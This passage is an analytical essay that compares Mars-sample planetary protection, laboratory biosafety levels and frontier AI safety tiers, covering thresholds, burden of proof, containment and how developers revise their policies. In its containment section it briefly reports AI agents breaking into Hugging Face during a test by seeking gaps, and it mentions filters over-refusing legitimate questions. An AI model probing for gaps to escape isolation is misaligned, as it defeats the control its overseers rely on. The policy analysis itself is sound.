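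SB 53 does not specify where a threshold should be. A developer can comply with a weak framework more easily than with a strong one, so the law may discourage ambitious promises. For example, Calvin criticizes Anthropic's separate "frontier compliance framework" as weaker than its main policy, with no binding provisions on how the company uses its models internally. The California law calls on developers to address the risks of internal use but lets them decide how.

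## What the three systems share and where they differ

Planetary protection, laboratory biosafety and AI safety levels all sort cases into tiers and set precautions for each. Anthropic modelled its AI safety levels on the biosafety levels, and SpaceNews likened the laboratory planned for Mars samples to those used to study Ebola, but no comparison of all three appears to have been published before this one.

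| | Planetary protection | Laboratory biosafety | AI safety levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is sorted | A mission type combined with a target body | Work with a biological agent | An AI model, by its dangerous abilities |
| What fixes the tier | Outbound: scientific interest and the chance of contamination. Return: whether the body might hold life | The agent's danger and the planned procedures | Test results and the developer's judgement |
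| Default tier when evidence is missing | Icy Worlds: Category III or IV. Mars samples: restricted return | Not automatically the lowest risk group; under the US draft policy, no work on some new agents until NIH agrees | No common default; Anthropic and OpenAI have added safeguards when they could not rule out a danger |
| Who decides and who reviews | The team proposes, COSPAR's panel reviews on request, and a national or international authority certifies | The scientist proposes and a biosafety committee sets the level; NIH decides some cases | The developer's management decides; outsiders review some reports |
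| What moves a case up or down | A new site, instrument or route; new evidence about the body | A new procedure, modification or treatment | A more capable model, better tools or tests, or a rewritten threshold |
| What the top tier demands | Restricted return: containment or sterilisation | BSL-4: sealed cabinets or air-supplied suits in an isolated zone | OpenAI's Critical level: safeguards during development as well as at release |
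| Whether anyone can refuse the activity | A government can; COSPAR cannot ground a mission, but its policy calls for abandoning an unsafe sample | Committees and NIH can withhold approval, and US agencies do not fund some experiments | Mainly the developer |
| What makes the rules binding | Agency rules, contracts and national law | Grant conditions and national law | Company policy, plus some duties under California and EU law |

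A mission's category and a laboratory's biosafety level both depend on planned work, which the planners can change. A Mars team can avoid Category IVc by landing somewhere drier, and a hospital can use a lower biosafety level if it tests a swab for bird flu without growing the virus. An AI developer has less control over a model after release because users choose the tasks, but it can restrict who has access, as OpenAI did with the full cyber abilities of GPT-6 Astra.

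In all three systems, the party that wants to go ahead makes the first assessment. In biosafety, a committee can then raise the level the scientist chose. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a staff member designated as the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. The company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve if the case for going ahead relies heavily on marginal risk, the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger from other developers' models.

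The case for opening Phobos samples in an ordinary laboratory is that they would add almost nothing to the Martian rock that already falls on Earth. An AI developer can similarly argue that it adds little to the danger other developers already pose. The argument is more reliable for Phobos because space agencies don't affect how many meteorites arrive, whereas AI developers respond to one another. If five companies were equally dangerous, each could truthfully say that its own withdrawal would leave four-fifths of the danger in place, and all five would continue.

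The systems also differ on whether some activities should happen at all. A biosafety level specifies how to do dangerous work, but the US policy of July 2026 bars federal funding for certain experiments however good the laboratory is. COSPAR has no category for missions that should not fly. OpenAI's framework permits the release of a Critical model with sufficient safeguards, and Anthropic no longer promises to pause. The US funding ban is the clearest prohibition among these, but a similar ban would have less effect on the leading AI developers because they do not depend on public grants.

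COSPAR's policy and the US biosafety manual are both advisory, but a laboratory cannot rewrite the manual to suit an experiment, whereas Anthropic can rewrite its own policy. Karnofsky (2026), who led the development of version 3, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had always been able to do this. Governments have also passed some laws on AI. *An Early Warning of Emerging Biosecurity Risks in Frontier LLMs* (2026) lists California's statute, the EU's AI Act, and a Chinese amendment that brought AI safety into the country's Cybersecurity Law.

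### A hazard nobody has observed

Planetary protection categories, biosafety levels and AI safety levels can all apply to hazards that nobody has seen cause harm, such as a microbe in a Martian rock, a virus that a laboratory plans to modify, or a new AI model.

Planetary protection rules restrict every sample from Mars before anyone knows whether it contains life. The mission team therefore has to provide containment from the start, and the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to release a sample. This burden is hard to meet because no test can prove that a rock is lifeless.

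Suppose scientists want to give a bat coronavirus a gene from an animal virus that no manual lists. Under the US draft policy, reviewers start with the highest risk group among the sources, and the committee may have to wait for NIH's approval. If the change could make the virus much more dangerous, the scientists also have to satisfy the funding policy.

The burden of proof again falls on those who want fewer precautions, but they can gather more evidence than the Mars team can. They can compare the virus with its relatives, study it under strict containment, and ask for a lower level if it proves too weak to replicate. *Biosafety regulations BMBL and their relevance for AI*, a summary whose author claims no expertise in biosafety, notes that when data are lacking, the US manual recommends safeguards that may be stricter than necessary.

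An AI developer usually builds a model before settling on its tier. In 2024 Anthropic stopped relying on tests chosen in advance and began to require an affirmative case that each model was far enough from the thresholds. The written requirement resembles the rule for Mars samples, but the company that has to make the case also judges whether it has succeeded.

The evidence may not show whether a risk is high or low. By February 2026, Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the biological risk from its models was low, because they passed most of the tests it could run quickly, but passing those tests did not show that the risk was high. The company also supported a long trial in a real laboratory. The results were still ambiguous, especially because more powerful models appear before such studies finish.

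Developers have responded by adding safeguards without waiting for a firm finding. *BioTIER* (2026), which presents a test of when models refuse biological questions, reports that Google DeepMind placed Gemini 3 Pro at its alert threshold for weapons but below the critical level, and added precautions anyway. The company did the same for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The cases differ more in timing than in the stated burden of proof. Mars teams plan to contain samples before bringing them to Earth and to relax containment as results come in, whereas AI developers train a model before deciding which safeguards it needs. Following the Mars approach would mean training every large model under the strictest safeguards at first, which would be expensive for the many models that turn out to be harmless.

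Reviewers give the modified virus a provisional level based on its parent. AI developers could take a similar approach, which would require less work, because a new model also has a predecessor. According to *BioTIER*, Anthropic judged Claude Opus 4.7 effectively unchanged from Opus 4.6, and expected Opus 4.8 without safeguards to match or exceed 4.7. Before training began, a developer could place each model in its predecessor's tier, or one tier higher if it expected a large improvement.

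### Precautions and danger

In COSPAR's first four categories, a higher tier means a more dangerous case only if spoiled research counts as danger, because bacteria on a Mars lander threaten nobody on Earth.

COSPAR could reply that contaminating the only other world with life would be a serious and permanent loss, and that its precautions increase with the chance of such a loss. That is a good defence of the precautions, but the numerals still mislead anyone who reads them as a scale of danger to people. MMX, for example, is in Category III on the way out but needs no containment on the way back.

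Biosafety levels match precautions to danger more closely, because they depend on what people will do with an agent as well as on the agent itself. AI tiers focus on the model, but Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, argue that the danger also depends on users' expertise and intentions, their access to laboratories and materials, and the safeguards in place. They find that AI helps mainly with digital tasks, and that the need for hands-on skill remains a substantial barrier in controlled laboratory studies.

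A model could therefore be much more dangerous when used by a skilled group with a laboratory than by a novice, although its tier would be the same. Chan and colleagues still support capability thresholds, as long as each one imposes proportionate duties on everyone involved in biological AI. For example, a company that makes DNA to order might have to screen its customers more carefully as models improve, even if it has never trained a model.

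### Fixed targets and moving ones

Moons are not always easy to classify, even though they stay much the same while scientists study them. The Earth's Moon went from Category I to Category II, and COSPAR then divided it by landing site, though the Moon itself had not changed. Likavčan calls the boundaries of Category II "very hard to define" because scientists keep revising their views on where Earth organisms can survive. A model's measured abilities depend on the tools and prompts that testers give it, which should make models harder to classify than moons. Models are easier in one respect, because testers can question a model thousands of times in a day, while nobody has drilled into Europa.

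A safety margin lasts when the target is fixed. COSPAR built a margin into its temperature limit, and a moon will not become more hospitable as technology improves. Anthropic's first policy set a sixfold buffer in scale between the models it tested and the thresholds. The company dropped the figure in 2024 because the science of evaluation was not mature enough to show how large the buffer should be. Users can also make a model more capable after release by connecting it to better tools, so a correct classification may not stay correct.

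The thresholds also change. In July 2026 Anthropic revised its threshold for automated AI research to exclude a case that had come up in discussion. In that case, AI tools make research twice as fast as it would otherwise be, but other sources of progress slow down enough to keep the overall pace constant. Anthropic excluded it because the threshold is meant to detect self-reinforcing acceleration. The choice is defensible, but it means that two models with identical abilities could be classified differently depending on how much progress was coming from other sources.

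Overall, a fixed target is easier to keep in a tier, though not always easier to put in one.

### Three kinds of containment

For a Mars sample, containment means a sealed barrier around a small, known amount of rock. The mission team can sterilise the rock, or leave it in space if something goes wrong on the return flight. A laboratory is harder to seal because staff, air and waste pass through it every day for years.

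Laboratories also have to prevent theft. *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance*, from the AI policy research centre GovAI, distinguishes measures against accidents from measures against diversion, in which someone takes dangerous material to misuse it. The two overlap, since controlling who can reach a pathogen also keeps untrained people away from it.

Escaped viruses and stolen software can both multiply, but a thief can copy an AI model's weights without removing anything. Counting what is left therefore will not reveal the theft, and deleting the original does not affect the copy. Anthropic's 2025 pledge to delete weights it could not secure would have worked only if the company acted before anyone had copied them.

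Scientists can study a virus without releasing any of it, but an AI developer has to let a model's answers reach people for the model to be useful. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) cites a similar argument that nobody could be certain of decontaminating a message from extraterrestrials, so a cautious recipient would have to destroy any complex one.

The comparison is extreme, because developers can test a model and filter its answers. But filtering differs from sterilising because a filter has to recognise which answers are dangerous, while enough heat will kill even an organism that nobody has identified. A filter that is too broad will also block legitimate scientific questions, a problem that *BioTIER* calls over-refusal.

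Models that can operate computers need isolation as well. Unlike a microbe, which escapes through any gap it happens to meet, an AI agent may look for gaps, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face during a test. An AI developer must therefore protect against theft, harmful answers and escape, and success at one gives little assurance about the others.

### Are pathogens a good model for AI?

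*Biosafety regulations BMBL and their relevance for AI* suggests that AI developers could borrow the biosafety manual's method: identify the hazards, assess the procedures, choose a level, consult outside experts, check the staff's skills and keep reviewing the result. It also suggests that a model's ability to copy itself, and how fast it does so, might correspond to a pathogen's ability to infect and spread. That parallel leaves out misuse. A model that never copies itself could still help someone make a weapon, and Anthropic first applied ASL-3 because of that danger.

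*Biorisk is an unhelpful analogy for AI risk* argues that the differences matter more than the similarities. Pathogens attack bodies, which scientists understand fairly well, whereas AI could also do harm through computers, infrastructure, the economy and politics. Biosafety has had standards and reporting for decades, while AI, according to the post, has no safety standards that developers must follow. California and the EU now impose some duties, which weakens that part of the argument. The range of ways AI could cause harm is still a good reason to doubt that one number could summarise a model's danger. Anthropic and OpenAI partly answer this objection by assessing different kinds of danger separately.

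Both posts also note that laboratory workers have a personal reason to follow the rules, because they may be the first to fall ill. Staff at AI developers and engineers who clean Mars landers face no comparable immediate danger. The biosafety summary suggests that rules for AI may therefore need to be legally binding. This seems right, although planetary scientists whose experiments depend on a clean spacecraft have a professional reason to care, which many AI engineers lack.

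*Levels of safety for AI and other technologies* offers a simpler scale for any technology, from those too dangerous for anyone to use safely to those so safe that nobody could do serious harm with them. The author calls the scale oversimplified. It may help people see what they disagree about, but it would be of little use to a committee choosing between BSL-2 and BSL-3.

### Are tiers a good way to make rules?

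Any system of tiers has thresholds where a small difference between cases makes a large difference to the rules. For example, if two lunar landers touch down about 6 km apart, one at 78.9°S and the other at 79.1°S, and both are outside any shadowed crater, only the second team must provide a full organic inventory. This does little harm because the inventory is only a list. The rules change much more between unrestricted and restricted Earth return, where the answer to a single question can decide whether a mission needs a high-containment laboratory.

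Intermediate tiers make the steps between levels smaller. Enhanced BSL-3 does this for dangerous influenza, and Google DeepMind's alert thresholds do it for AI models. But each new tier adds another boundary to argue over, and COSPAR abandoned Category II* partly because mission teams found it unclear.

Sharp jumps in requirements between levels also create pressure to classify downwards. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, explain that Anthropic's old policy gave the company a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could bring very costly safeguards or even a pause. This can affect the result even if everyone is honest. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model sits exactly on a threshold and each of three independent tests is equally likely to place it above or below. The chance that at least one test places it below is 1 − 0.5³, or about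 88%. A developer that can choose which test to trust will usually find a reassuring one, so it should decide how to combine the results before it sees them.

Anthropic's remedy was to reduce the consequences of crossing a threshold, with the drawback that declaring one crossed now has less effect. In November 2026, it disclosed that it had met the threshold for automated AI research. This fits the theory that lighter consequences encourage candour, but the company's stock market listing may explain the disclosure equally well.

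Commenters on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* objected that a company has not committed to pausing if it can withdraw the commitment whenever it likes. One wrote that people had made career decisions based on the old promise. Karnofsky replied that people should expect a new kind of framework to change dramatically, and that his earlier writing had allowed for escape clauses in case competitors did not follow. Williams and Freund point out that the old policy contained such a clause in a footnote. They would rather Anthropic say honestly what it will do than make a promise it would not keep, but they criticise the company for still largely "grading its own homework".

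Numerical limits can also suggest more accuracy than anyone has, as with the one-in-a-million limit for Phobos samples and the threshold for automated AI research. One argument for them is that they give outsiders something to check. METR could question how close Anthropic was to its threshold because the company had set it at a twofold acceleration. If the policy had referred only to "dramatic" acceleration, METR and Anthropic could have argued without finding out where they disagreed.

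Anthropic came to think that its own levels were too rigid. It now considers a fixed list of controls a poor way to prepare for future models, and it found that dangerous abilities do not naturally fall into discrete levels. A model might be very good at hacking but mediocre at biology. Anthropic therefore recommends that developers across the industry make a strong argument that their safeguards are good enough. The WHO similarly replaced its four biosafety levels with risk assessment.

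Tiers are useful in practice because people can prepare for them. A laboratory for Mars samples takes years to build, so its planners need to know the containment level long before the samples arrive. Anthropic also says it built better classifiers because it needed them to meet ASL-3. Engineers have less to work towards when the requirement is instead to make a good argument later.

Tiers also allow comparison if everyone uses the same ones. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) argued that AI needed a tiered approach to balance safety with innovation, and called for developers and policymakers to agree on the levels. They have not agreed, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that developers' frameworks cover similar risks but use different tiers. xAI, for example, sets thresholds by scores on public benchmarks. A scientist can expect "BSL-3"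 to mean roughly the same thing in different countries, but someone comparing ASL-3 with OpenAI's High level has to read both policies.
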